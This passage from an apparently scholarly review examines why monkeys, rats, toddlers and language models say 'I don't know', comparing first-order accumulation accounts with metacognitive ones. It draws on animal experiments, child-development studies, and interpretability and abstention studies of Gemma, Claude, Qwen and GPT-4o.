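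The network shows that a three-way choice is enough to produce the monkeys' behaviour, but it does not show that monkeys make such a choice. Still, both the network and Kiani and Shadlen's model explain the behaviour with signals about the motion of dots, and neither has a variable for what the monkey knows.

Macaques also decline difficult memory trials. This is harder to explain by middling stimuli, since an item that a monkey has forgotten isn't in the middle of any scale. The first-order explanation is that a weak memory of the item makes the monkey decline, as in Carruthers's rule that an animal takes the test only if the item was on the screen.

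Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal reported in 2007 that rats also decline hard trials. Their rats classed a burst of noise as short or long and earned six food pellets for a right answer, none for a wrong one and three for declining. They declined more often when the length was close to the dividing line, and on hard trials they were more accurate when they had chosen to answer than when they had to. Critics pointed out that both results would follow if the rats had learned to decline noises that seemed middling in length. They also objected that the three pellets rewarded declining directly, so a rat might decline whenever its tendency to make either of the other responses was weak. Guessing would also have earned three pellets on average, so a rat had little to gain from knowing when it was guessing.

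Later studies have tested whether rats look for information they lack, with mixed results. In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, rats looked behind themselves much more often in a memory task that required it than in a simple reaction task. *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* reports that four rats failed to seek information in advance. However, the sample was small, and early studies of pigeons also failed before later ones succeeded.

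*A neural circuit model of decision uncertainty and change-of-mind* describes the experiment that gives the strongest sign of a separate confidence signal in rats. Rats made a choice, then waited for a reward or gave up. When researchers inactivated neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, the rats' decisions to give up changed, but their choices remained as accurate as before. This selective effect is what one would expect if the rats evaluated their choices separately from making them. But, as with brain stimulation in people, it doesn't show that the confidence came from separate evidence.

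### "Uncertain" and "middle" keys

If an escape response is only a response to middling stimuli, people should use it just as they use a key labelled "middle". One experiment tested this with 60 students, who judged boxes of lit pixels at 42 levels of density. Half of them had keys for "sparse", "dense" and "uncertain". Levels 1 to 21 were sparse and the rest were dense. A right answer gained one point, a wrong answer lost three points and set off an eight-second buzz, and "uncertain" moved on to the next box with no change in points. The other students had a "middle" key instead of the "uncertain" key. "Middle" was the right answer for levels 19 to 24, and it gained or lost points like the other two keys.

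If a student with the "uncertain" key has a chance p of being right, she can expect to gain p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points by answering, so she should decline whenever p is below 75%.

Without time pressure, students used the "uncertain" and "middle" keys mostly for boxes near the centre of the scale, and took just over a second to press either. When they had to respond within half a second, the range of densities for which they pressed "uncertain" shrank from 6.3 levels to 3.1. Their use of "middle" hardly changed, from 27% of responses to 28%. Hurrying probably makes people's judgements less accurate, so the students with the "uncertain" key should, if anything, have pressed it more often.

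Experimenters found a similar difference in four macaques by giving them a second task. When the macaques also had to hold something in memory, they used the uncertainty response much less often, but they used a "middle" response about as often as before. Capuchin monkeys learned to use a "middle" response, but most of them hardly used an uncertainty response for the same stimuli.

These results are hard to explain if "uncertain" and "middle" are two names for the same range of impressions. The uncertainty response evidently needs time or mental resources that the "middle" response doesn't. That counts against the standard rival explanation, at least for people and macaques, but it doesn't show what the time and resources are for. The student might use them to think about her own ignorance, to weigh the payoffs, or to hold back two partly prepared responses. Also, unlike "middle", the "uncertain"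 key never earned a point, and people in a hurry may neglect a key that earns nothing.

Time pressure could make an accumulator with a deadline produce either more or fewer "I don't know" answers. In the worked example with no evidence, a deadline of one second and boundaries at ±1, the man says "I don't know" on 37% of trials. Halving only the deadline raises this to 69%. But people in a hurry tend to settle for less evidence, and if we halve the distance to the boundaries as well, the figure falls to 11%. A middling density, by contrast, can be evidence for "middle", so the total for that answer can grow as quickly as the totals for "sparse" and "dense". A first-order account can therefore explain why time pressure affects the "I don't know" key and not the "middle" key, although it has to assume that the boundaries move in.

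### From asking for help to saying "I don't know"

Children ask for help before they can say what they don't know. Louise Goupil and colleagues found in 2016 that 20-month-olds turned to a parent more often when they had not seen where a toy was hidden or no longer remembered. At three and a half, children who have learned pairs of items will skip some questions about them, and they do badly if they have to answer those questions later. Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024), in *Three- and 5-year-old children know their current belief might be wrong*, argue that neither behaviour requires an understanding of belief. A child who lacks the information can avoid a decision or ask someone.

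Toddlers also do this outside the laboratory. According to *Growing Communicators*, they approach their caregivers for information or help about five times an hour. By the time they learn to say "I don't know", they have had a lot of practice coping without an answer.

Children start saying "I don't know" at about two. *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* reports on 64 American children who were recorded every four months between the ages of 14 and 42 months. By 22 months, a fifth of them had turned up their palms to show that they didn't know something. Statements such as "I don't know" appeared between 22 and 26 months and then quickly became more common. On the first-order hypothesis, a toddler could learn the phrase from failed searches, as when someone asks her where her shoe is and she can't think where it is.

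Accumulation models seem to describe toddlers' decisions reasonably well. In two experiments, 160 toddlers aged 25 to 32 months saw two partly covered pictures and had to find the one that an experimenter named. The pictures were either similar, such as an elephant and a bear, or dissimilar, such as an elephant and broccoli. In the first experiment, the toddlers touched the correct picture on 71% of similar trials and 86% of dissimilar ones. The fitted drift, which is the rate at which evidence accumulates in the model, was 0.28 for similar pictures and 0.51 for dissimilar ones.

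The fitted boundaries were also slightly closer together for similar pictures, which means that toddlers settled for less evidence on hard trials. A toddler can't adjust her boundaries to the difficulty of a trial before she has seen the pictures. Either she registers the difficulty as she looks, as the monitoring hypothesis would suggest, or her boundaries move closer together over time on every trial and so end up closer on slow trials.

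More surprisingly, in the first experiment, toddlers with a higher drift said "I don't know" more often in everyday life, according to their parents, even after the researchers controlled for age and vocabulary. If toddlers used the phrase only when they failed to reach a boundary, those with a higher drift should use it less often, because faster accumulation leads to fewer failures. Perhaps toddlers who accumulate evidence quickly can more easily tell a successful search from a failed one, and so learn sooner when to use the phrase. That would be compatible with a first-order account of each report, but it adds a step in which the child learns to connect the phrase with the failure.

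*Two-year-olds' visual exploration of response options during memory decisions predicts metamemory monitoring* (Leckey, Selmeczy and Ghetti, 2025) reports a study of whether such early behaviour predicts how well children later judge their own memory. At age two, 176 children saw a series of pictures and then tried to pick out the familiar picture from each of several pairs. About a year later, most of them did a similar task and also pointed to one of three drawings to show how sure they were. At three, children were better at reporting more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones if, at two, they had looked back and forth between the pictures more often, answered faster or remembered more. Their use of mental-state language, such as "I don't know", did not predict this ability.

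Leckey and colleagues mention two interpretations of behaviour such as asking for help. It may come from a rudimentary kind of monitoring that later becomes conscious, or from a general tendency to choose the less risky option. Looking back and forth between two pictures at age two is linked to confidence at age three, which fits the first interpretation better, though looking back and forth is also just a good way to compare pictures.

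If two-year-olds who say "I don't know" were representing their own ignorance, we might expect those who said it most to be better at judging their memories at three. The study gives some evidence against this, but the measures were noisy. At two, the children as a group chose the familiar picture no more often than chance, and at three they were barely more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

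### Claiming to know what is in the box

In 2012 Rohwer, Kloo and Perner published a test that children fail for years after they have learned to say "I don't know". An experimenter shows a child two toys, hides one of them in a box behind a screen, and asks her whether she knows what is in the box. She can't know which toy it is, but until about five or six, children tend to say they know. The same children usually answer correctly if they have seen a particular toy go in, or if they have seen no toys at all. Since they can use "know" and "don't know" correctly in those cases, their mistake with two toys is puzzling.

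Rohwer and her co-authors thought that young children don't yet understand where their knowledge comes from. A child who doesn't understand that she needed to see which toy went in must be answering the question in some other way. She may say that she knows whenever a possible answer comes to mind. When she has seen no toys, nothing comes to mind, and she says that she doesn't know. When she has seen a ball and a car, she thinks of the ball and says that she knows. On this explanation, having no answer come to mind is enough to make a child say "I don't know", so children can say it from the age of two, but they fail the test because the toys they have seen bring a possible answer to mind.

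The same explanation also fits the finding that preschool children often claim to have always known a word they have just learned. The word comes to mind when they hear the question, and they seem not to remember a time when it didn't. If they had thought *I do not know this word* the day before, we might expect them to remember that thought sometimes, although small children forget many of their thoughts.

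Young children may instead be able to represent their ignorance but have trouble showing it. They may lack words for being unsure. After some training, three-year-olds can point to an unsure-looking face when they have given a wrong answer. They may also find the question odd, because the person asking what is in the box put the toy there.

Helming and colleagues offer evidence that three-year-olds have some understanding of their own beliefs. In their experiment, 77 children aged three or five looked into two boxes and pointed to the one with, say, a toy dog in it. A puppet then looked and either agreed or disagreed, and the child could look again before making a final choice. Children of both ages looked again more often when the puppet disagreed. Of the three-year-olds, 13 looked again more often after disagreement, five more often after agreement, and 14 equally often after either.

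Helming and colleagues take this to show that the children knew their belief might be wrong. But a child would look again if they only thought that the dog might be in the other box, which is a thought about the dog rather than about their own belief. After a disagreement, the children were also more likely to look first in the box the puppet had pointed to. They may have been checking the evidence there, or the pointing may have drawn their attention to it. The three-year-olds didn't pass standard tests of whether children understand that a belief can be false.

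*Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others* gave 36 three- and four-year-olds a practical reason to consider what they knew by letting them choose whether to tell a man called Max which toy was in a box or leave it to the experimenter. They agreed to tell him on 63% of trials when they had seen the toy go in, 47% when they had seen two toys that might be inside and 33% when they had seen no toy. This decline is what one would expect if children are sensitive to their ignorance. But they refused on more than a third of trials when they knew the answer, so refusing must have other causes, such as shyness. Only the four-year-olds' gestures of uncertainty varied with what they had seen.

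In *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026) have now found that many three-year-olds can say that they don't know in this situation. An experimenter hid one of three toy animals in a box and left. A partner, who didn't know which animal was in the box and needed the right answer to win a sticker, asked the child, "Do you know which animal it is?" In one version, the child sat in front of a blurry window in the box, and in another she faced a solid side. In a third, there was no partner, and the experimenter who had hidden the animal asked the question.

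| Who asked, and what the child could see | Trials on which three-year-olds admitted ignorance |
| --- | --- |
| Partner, blurry window | 81% |
| Partner, solid side | 63% |
| Experimenter, solid side | 45% |
| Kim and colleagues' direct question | 30% |
| Rohwer and colleagues' direct question | 22% |

When they could see the animal clearly, three-year-olds denied knowing on fewer than 5% of trials in each of these three versions. Most of the correct admissions of ignorance also came in reply to the first question, so the children were not just changing their answers because they were asked twice.

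Meyer and colleagues suspect that children do better when someone needs the information, which would fit the proposal that people use explicit metacognition mainly to cooperate with others. The difference between the second and third versions was in that direction but was not statistically reliable. Other changes may also have helped. The children learned in a warm-up that it was all right to admit not knowing. The question was about *which* animal was in the box, whereas a child who has seen two toys might reasonably think she knows *what* is in it. A guess was also more likely to be wrong with three animals than with two toys.

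The results suggest that three-year-olds can report partial ignorance. But five-year-olds admitted ignorance on only 61% of trials in front of the blurry window, and they should do at least as well as three-year-olds if the ability simply grows with age.

The three-year-olds' success also shows that they don't always claim to know when a possible answer comes to mind, since three animals could have come to mind here. They must be sensitive to whether one candidate stands out from the others. An accumulator with a deadline is sensitive to this if its boundaries are far enough apart. A child whose mistake would lose her partner a sticker has a reason to be more cautious in this way, and she could still answer confidently when she had seen the animal.

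A child might guess the lion, see the lion come out of the box, and still say that she hadn't known. That would be harder to explain this way, because her search would have ended with a winner that turned out to be right. Like the quiz contestant, she would be distinguishing a correct guess from knowledge. Meyer and colleagues asked their questions before anyone opened the box, so their experiments don't show whether three-year-olds can do this.

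## Tracing what makes a language model say it does not know

By the time a toddler says "I don't know", she has heard other people say it many times, and she has also not known things herself, such as where her shoes were. A language model is first exposed to the phrase in text during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it predicts the next token in an enormous collection of documents. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. If a politician says "I don't know" in an interview, the model becomes slightly more likely to produce those words in similar interviews, whether or not it could have supplied the answer.

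A model might say "I don't know" because people tend to say it at that point in texts of that kind. This explanation competes with both main hypotheses because it requires neither a representation of ignorance nor a failed search. People also pick up phrases from each other, and animals learn to press whichever key is rewarded, but monkeys don't learn from millions of others' reports of uncertainty, as language models do.

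### Ministers who say they do not know

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early 20th century. They gave it no further training in conversation or in admitting ignorance. To test what it had learned about history, they measured its perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. At a perplexity of 31, the model is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between 31 equally likely ones.

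The experiment used 92 descriptions of real events, 92 of invented events and 92 that mixed the two. In one mixture, a real poet passes the imperial examination in the right year and then presents the art of flying. The average perplexity was 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for mixtures. Memorised sentences can't explain the difference, since the complete descriptions of real events occurred at most once in the training texts.

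If the cause of this difference also controlled the model's words, the model should have hedged more on unfamiliar kinds of question. Chen and colleagues generated 30 to 50 answers to each question and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of". The model hedged in 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar kinds of question and 8.3% of answers to familiar ones. In the old texts, a minister often begins with "this foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed, confident answer. The model apparently copied this stock phrase where it fitted the style.

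They found that models trained on other texts hedged differently. Four versions of GPT-2, trained on English web pages, hedged in roughly 4% of answers whether or not the question was familiar. The largest version completed "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people". Three Japanese models, trained largely on Wikipedia and web text, almost never hedged.

The reversal in the Chinese model is weak evidence because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run, and Chen and colleagues call it suggestive. The stronger evidence is that none of the eight models hedged reliably more on unfamiliar questions. But the English test had only 30 questions and the Japanese test ten, and the largest model had 1.56 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. Perplexity also measures how unusual a description is, not whether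 the model has the answer to a question. The English and Japanese tests also measured hedging and perplexity on different text.

Chen and colleagues conclude that pretraining alone doesn't teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks an answer. That seems right for the models they studied, though a larger model might learn to do this better from texts in which people admit ignorance.

A model can evidently produce the words "I don't know" just by copying. This doesn't refute the representation hypothesis, because the words don't always report ignorance. A minister who says he doesn't know and then answers at length is being polite. A sentence can count as a report of ignorance only if saying it depends on whether the speaker lacks the answer. Later training can create that dependence.

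### Training on admissions of ignorance

After pretraining, developers train a model on example conversations and reward the answers that people or automated graders prefer. Some developers include examples of declining to answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that Llama 3's developers at Meta looked for questions that the model answered confidently and wrongly, then trained it on generated refusals to those questions. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar practice for Google's Gemma 2, whose developers report that data encouraging refusals made it more factual. Kazei found no mention of such training in the published account of Alibaba's Qwen3.

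The models behave accordingly. Kazei asked small versions of all three the same 784 factual questions, and each got 30% to 32% right. When a question was labelled as being about events after the training cutoff (the date at which a model's training texts end) and the model failed to answer it correctly, Llama abstained 97.5% of the time and Qwen 37%, with Gemma in between. On PopQA, a separate set of factual questions, Llama abstained 62.9% of the time and Qwen 1.7%.

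The models are about equally accurate on Kazei's questions, so the gap must come mostly from something other than how much they know. Training on refusals is the obvious candidate, but the three families also differ in their other data and methods. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the effect of later training on such abilities as an open question. The figures on abstention come from models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to how often the large commercial models of 2026 abstain.

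Later training can also discourage "I don't know". Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, so the model should always guess. A penalty for wrong answers would make it worth abstaining on hard questions, as in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments with people. Human raters can have a similar effect if they prefer confident answers. Chen and colleagues cite research from 2024 that found a bias against hedged text in the preference data used to train models. A model could therefore say "I don't know" less often after training without learning any more facts.

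Training on refusals makes a model more likely to abstain on similar questions, but the developers don't specify what counts as similar. The model might learn to respond to a question's wording, such as an obscure name or a recent year, or to an internal signal that varies with whether it can produce the answer.

### Names that the model recognises

Ferrando and colleagues found an internal signal of the right kind. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

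To study the models' activations, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct those activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large set. Researchers call these directions features and label them by the texts that activate them. One feature was active on names like "LeBron James". Another was active on "Wilson Brown", a player who doesn't exist, and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features responded this way for all four kinds of name.

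Both features came from the pretrained version of Gemma 2, but they also affected the chat version. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller chat model abstained on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they prevented the model from using that feature, it abstained much less often than normal. The effects were weaker in two larger models. Pretraining apparently produced the signal, and later training connected it to saying "I don't know." That would explain how Chen and colleagues' model could distinguish real from invented history without hedging appropriately.

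*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. When someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, a group of "can't answer" features makes the model abstain. Features that mark the assistant's turn in a conversation help activate this group, so the model abstains by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for a known name and a known answer suppress the "can't answer" group. Strengthening the known-name and known-answer features when the question was about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport. Weakening them when the question was about Jordan sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical".

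This explanation is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the researchers often had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get an effect. They also chose cases where their method worked, and report that it gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

The arrangement resembles Insabato and colleagues' simulated network, which selects the sure reward unless one of the answers suppresses that option. In Claude, recognising a name helps to suppress "can't answer", but the model can recognise a name without knowing the answer, so it can stop abstaining too soon.

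Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked about the less famous Josh Batson, it said it could not confidently name one. Several of the features for known names and answers were weakly active when the model was asked about Karpathy, and it declined to answer once the researchers suppressed them enough.

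Familiar cues mislead people in a similar way, but people can still say at once that they don't know the telephone number of Woody Allen's parents. A model that relied only on recognising names would make up a number, so the comparison with human familiarity is only partly accurate.

### What an "unknown name" feature represents

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that their features may be a form of self-knowledge, though perhaps one limited to recalling facts. They sorted the names by whether the model itself could recall facts about them. But the names a model knows about are mostly those that appear often in its training texts, so the feature could simply represent that a name is rare, which is a fact about the name rather than about the model.

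They also asked the chat model questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" and compared its scores for "yes" and "no". Strengthening the "known" feature for unknown names moved the scores slightly towards "yes", and strengthening the "unknown" feature for known names moved them towards "no". So the same features influence both whether the model declines to answer and what it says about its own knowledge. But without any intervention, the model leaned towards "yes" for unknown names, much as young children claim to know which toy is in the box.

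The "unknown" feature interferes with the search for an answer as well as prompting abstention. To recall a fact, Gemma 2 first gathers information at the last token of the name, and later parts of the network copy the relevant fact from there to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made those later parts attend less to the name, even when the model knew it. One would expect this if the search and abstention depended on the same first-order process, whereas a separate evaluation would affect only abstention.

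If Gemma 2 had a general representation of being unable to answer, researchers should be able to find it using one kind of unanswerable question and then use it to recognise other kinds. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, starting with questions about a passage that might or might not contain the answer. The best single features distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions about 80% of the time. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on all the activations, did so about 90% of the time.

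They then tried the same features and probes on other material, such as equations with an undefined variable and questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities. The features and probes both did well on the equations, but the probes did badly on the celebrity questions and the features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. Some other features worked well for particular kinds of question. Gemma 2 may therefore have different signals for different reasons it can't answer. Heindrich and colleagues think the standard way of searching for features can miss good ones, so a general signal might still exist.

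### Questions that mention a recent year

A question's wording can also directly prompt a model to abstain. Kazei's ConfabQA contains 784 questions, including some about well-known facts, some about obscure facts from before the training cutoff, and some labelled as being about later events. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B, which answered without writing out reasoning.

| Kind of question | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
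| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well known | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| Labelled post-cutoff | 95 | 246 | 147 |

When Kazei asked who won the Academy Award for best actor in 1968, the model confidently named the wrong winner. It got 156 questions about earlier facts wrong and did not abstain on any of them. All 147 of its abstentions were on post-cutoff questions, nearly all of which name a year, and almost every abstention began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". If lacking an answer were enough to make this model abstain, it should have abstained on at least some of the obscure questions. A learned association between recent years and a stock phrase explains the pattern better.

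A recent year was not enough to make the model abstain, though, since it answered 341 of the 488 post-cutoff questions. To see what else mattered, Kazei trained a linear probe on the activations just before the first word of the reply to predict whether the model would abstain or answer wrongly. On post-cutoff questions, the probe was 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only the question's text.

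The activations' advantage over the question was about 3 points or less for distinguishing right answers from the rest, which is within the noise. So the activations were more informative than the question about whether Qwen would abstain, but little more informative about whether it would be right. Kazei points out that the activations had to contain information about abstaining in some form, because the model was about to choose its opening word.

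Other studies also need to compare their probes with a classifier given only the text. On Kazei's questions, such a classifier could tell post-cutoff questions from earlier ones about 95% of the time. If a model gets most of the later questions wrong, a probe that detects only a recent year can appear to detect ignorance.

Kazei next took 30 post-cutoff questions that Qwen had answered wrongly and pushed the model's activations in the direction associated with abstaining. When the push was nearly as large as the activations themselves, 97% of the replies opened with words typical of an abstention, but only 30% were abstentions. In the rest, the model went on to give an answer. When Kazei forced the opening words and left the activations alone, about a third of the replies were abstentions. With only 30 questions, the true rates could differ somewhat, but the direction seems to do little more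 than select the first words.

The opposite push gives a reason to think that Qwen's abstentions were at least somewhat related to its ignorance. Kazei applied it to 30 questions on which the model had abstained. Qwen still abstained on about five, gave wrong answers to 23 and got two right. It was therefore right on 8% of the questions it now answered, compared with 28% of the post-cutoff questions it had answered without the push. The same push left 93% of its originally correct answers correct, so it had not simply disrupted the model's memory.

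Monkeys show the same pattern, doing better on trials they choose to answer. In both cases, a cue in the stimulus could be responsible. Most of the post-cutoff questions came from files written to elicit abstentions, and those questions may have been harder and more obviously about recent events.

Llama 3.2 3B's abstentions are harder to explain by the wording of the questions alone. On two general sets of factual questions, a probe of the model's internal activations predicted abstentions with accuracy 18 and 25 points higher than the best classifier of the text. Meta's developers had chosen training examples according to what Llama 3 got wrong, so an internal signal of likely errors would have been more useful to the model than a rule about years.

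Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default, the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. He says that Gemma 2, like Claude, abstains by default, citing Ferrando and colleagues, although their experiments show more directly that certain features raise or lower how often it abstains. If defaults differ between models, no single mechanism explains why language models say "I don't know". Claude's default abstention stays in place when a name is unfamiliar, while Qwen seems to abstain only when something in the question triggers it.

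ConfabQA is a single-author preprint about small models, and a copy of Qwen3-1.7B graded the replies. Of the 488 post-cutoff questions, 107 have answers with recorded dates before the stated cutoff, and many of the reference answers are unchecked. These faults make the accuracy figures less reliable, but they matter less for the main result, because a mistaken reference answer can't turn an abstention into an attempt to answer.

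### Accumulation without a stopping time

A signal can build up from layer to layer within a single forward pass. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, features got better at distinguishing known from unknown names until about the ninth layer, then levelled off. But every pass has the same number of layers, so a pass resembles an experiment in which people must answer after a fixed time, with no boundary that lets them answer sooner.

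The pass also can't end without a response, because the last layer always gives every token a score. "I don't know" therefore has to beat the other responses, as the third accumulator does, rather than occur by default when time runs out. It might win because the probability is divided among many answers. The probability of a token is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. Suppose someone asks where a stranger was born, and 20 cities have a logit of 2 each while the opening of "I don't know" has a logit of 4. Each city gets a probability of about 4% and "I don't know" gets 27%. If the system always picks the most probable token, it abstains. If one city's logit rises to 6, that city gets 67% and "I don't know" falls to 9%.

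This would be a first-order route to abstention, because the score for "I don't know" is the same in both cases and only the evidence for the cities changes. But it doesn't describe Qwen well. On the questions where Qwen abstained, the typical opening words had a combined probability of about 97%, so they would have been more likely than even an answer that received all the remaining probability. It doesn't describe Claude 3.5 Haiku either, if recognising a name lowers the support for abstaining.

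Written reasoning is closer to accumulation, because its length can vary. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) tested seven models on a task much like judging moving dots. They showed each model a series of letters, one at a time, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. In a typical series of 40, one letter appeared 22 times and the other 18. When the models answered directly, they did little better than chance, and the last few letters influenced them far more than the rest. They did better if they wrote out their reasoning first, and all the letters then counted almost equally. In the examples Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back through the letters and wrote down running counts.

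The language models reasoned somewhat longer when the counts were close, as an accumulator with boundaries would, but the number of letters affected the length of their reasoning much more, as one would expect if they recounted the whole series and then compared the totals. They integrated the evidence, but apparently without a boundary that could end the count early, and the first-order account of "I don't know" needs a rule for stopping. Xue and colleagues also caution that their measurements show how the letters affected the answer, but do not establish that there is an accumulator inside the model.

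They also had the models play ten games in a row without written reasoning, and told them after each game whether they had been right. The models' answers got worse over the games while their confidence rose. A toddler may learn when to say "I don't know" from failed searches, but the models did not learn this from feedback on their failures, at least within one conversation.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning for problems that people more often got wrong. Slow accumulation of evidence could explain this, but so could harder problems having more steps. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) provides more direct support for accumulation. People and language models gathered evidence over a series of rounds, and the researchers fitted a behavioural model to both, with parameters including memory and strategy. In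 the language model gpt-oss-20b, activations changed from round to round as the behavioural model predicted. This is some evidence of a changing internal quantity like a decision variable, but it doesn't show that such a quantity determines when a language model gives up.

One could test that by dividing the written reasoning into sentences, as *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) does, and estimating after each sentence how strongly the model favours each possible answer. If abstention comes from failed accumulation, it should mostly follow reasoning in which the model never favoured one answer much more than the others. If the model stops at a fixed deadline, abstentions should also cluster near a certain length of reasoning, whereas a model that gives up when progress slows should stop sooner on hopeless questions.

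A model's written reasoning can also contain a sentence such as "I don't remember this person", which becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Kazei's forced openings show that such words can lead to an abstention even when nobody has altered the activations. A statement about the model's ignorance could therefore help cause its final "I don't know", as the representation hypothesis requires. But the statement might itself be a stock phrase, like the minister's, and *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* warns that written reasoning can diverge from the process that produces the answer. A researcher would have to trace what caused the statement, as with the final "I don't know", to find out whether it reflects ignorance.

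## Testing whether a language model evaluates its own answer

When a language model abstains, it may be responding to the same scores that select its answers, or to a separate evaluation of an answer it has already produced. Much of the direct evidence comes from studies at Google DeepMind led by Dharshan Kumaran. Nathaniel Daw, who proposed the second-order model of confidence with Stephen Fleming, worked on three of them. The studies use designs from experiments on people and animals, and they provide evidence for both explanations.

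### Withholding answers when two logits are close

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, asked whether the scores behind a model's answer behave like the decision variable in a perceptual experiment. In one task, models saw two patches of visual noise and had to say which had the higher contrast. The sign of the difference between the two answers' logits determines the choice, and its size, D, shows how strongly the model favours that choice. If we consider only these two answers, the probability of the favoured one is

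1 / (1 + exp(−D))

which is 73% when D = 1 and 95% when D = 3. This is the probability that the model produces the answer, which need not match how often the answer is right.

A person who sees the same picture twice may get two different impressions, but these models compute identical logits for identical pictures. The researchers therefore made many pictures with the same difference in contrast but different random noise. Among pictures of equal difficulty, the main model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, was right more often when D was larger. As the contrast difference grew, D rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones, which is the folded X. Two Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3 gave similar results, except that one Gemma model's D stayed flat for wrong answers about contrast. The folded X also appeared when Qwen answered from memory which of two cities had more people, although it got only 62% of those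 questions right.

Kumaran and colleagues then let Qwen withdraw its answers about contrast. They showed it each picture again with its earlier answer, and it chose between giving that answer to a user and abstaining. They told it to abstain unless it thought the answer had at least a 60% chance of being correct. Qwen abstained on 87.7% of trials, and the answers it didn't withdraw were right 99.95% of the time.

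A rule that withholds the answers with the smallest D would have made the same decision as Qwen on 91.6% of trials. Much of that agreement could be chance, because two unrelated rules that each withhold 87.7% of answers would agree on 78% of trials (0.877² + 0.123²). But if the rule lets through as many answers as Qwen did, Qwen also let through about two-thirds of them, compared with 12% expected by chance.

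D also predicted abstention better than the actual difference in contrast did. If we pair a trial on which Qwen abstained with one on which it answered, the abstention trial has the smaller D in 84% of pairs and the smaller contrast difference in 80% (AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80, where 0.5 is chance). So a threshold on a first-order signal explains much of what Qwen did, although D came from the earlier pass and Qwen could look at the picture again before deciding.

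The effect of the prompt's 60% threshold is harder to explain. Qwen's withheld answers were right 91.2% of the time. If Qwen had withheld them because it estimated that each had less than a 60% chance of being right, its estimates would have been at least 31 points too low on average. The researchers got well-calibrated probabilities by dividing D by a constant, so Qwen's logits contained enough information for an outside observer to follow the instruction, even though Qwen didn't follow it.

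The researchers chose 60% by trial and error, because Qwen almost always answered with more permissive prompts and almost always abstained with stricter ones. The number probably did little except make Qwen more likely to abstain. Like the boundary of an accumulator, a threshold on D can determine the response even if it doesn't represent a probability.

Kumaran and colleagues also say that their tests can't show whether D follows the probability of being right or the raw strength of the evidence. Suppose one patch seems stronger than the other by the same amount in a clear picture and in a grainy one. The raw evidence is equally strong in both, but it is less reliable in the grainy picture, so the probability of being right is lower. To find out, the researchers would have had to vary reliability separately from contrast.

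### GPT-4o's threshold

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a four-phase experiment using factual questions with four possible answers. In the first phase, GPT-4o had to answer and got 63.7% of 1,000 questions right. In the second, it could choose a fifth option to abstain, which it did on 56.6% of questions, and it got 69.1% of the rest right. GPT-4o was warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, though every question had one. Its abstentions could therefore have meant "none of these" as easily as "I don't know".

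The researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase from its token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. This confidence predicted abstention in the second phase much better than the question's difficulty did. It also predicted abstention better than measures of the question's topic and wording, but those measures kept only 23% of the variation in the original measurements. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out a learned response to wording of the kind Kazei found in Qwen3.

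GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. It would be natural to imagine GPT-4o comparing its confidence with a stored value of 77%, but the figure comes from an equation that the researchers fitted to its behaviour. When they used confidence as the only predictor, they got

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(4.871C − 2.746))

where C is confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This equals one half when C = 2.746 / 4.871, or 56%. The threshold evidently depends a good deal on what else is in the equation.

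In the fourth phase, the researchers told GPT-4o which confidence threshold to use, from 0% to 100%. It abstained more often at higher thresholds, but far too often overall. According to the fitted equation, it abstained half the time when the instructed threshold (in per cent) was 1.80 times its confidence (in per cent) minus 97.6.

| GPT-4o's confidence | Instructed threshold at which it abstained half the time |
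| --- | --- |
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 28% |
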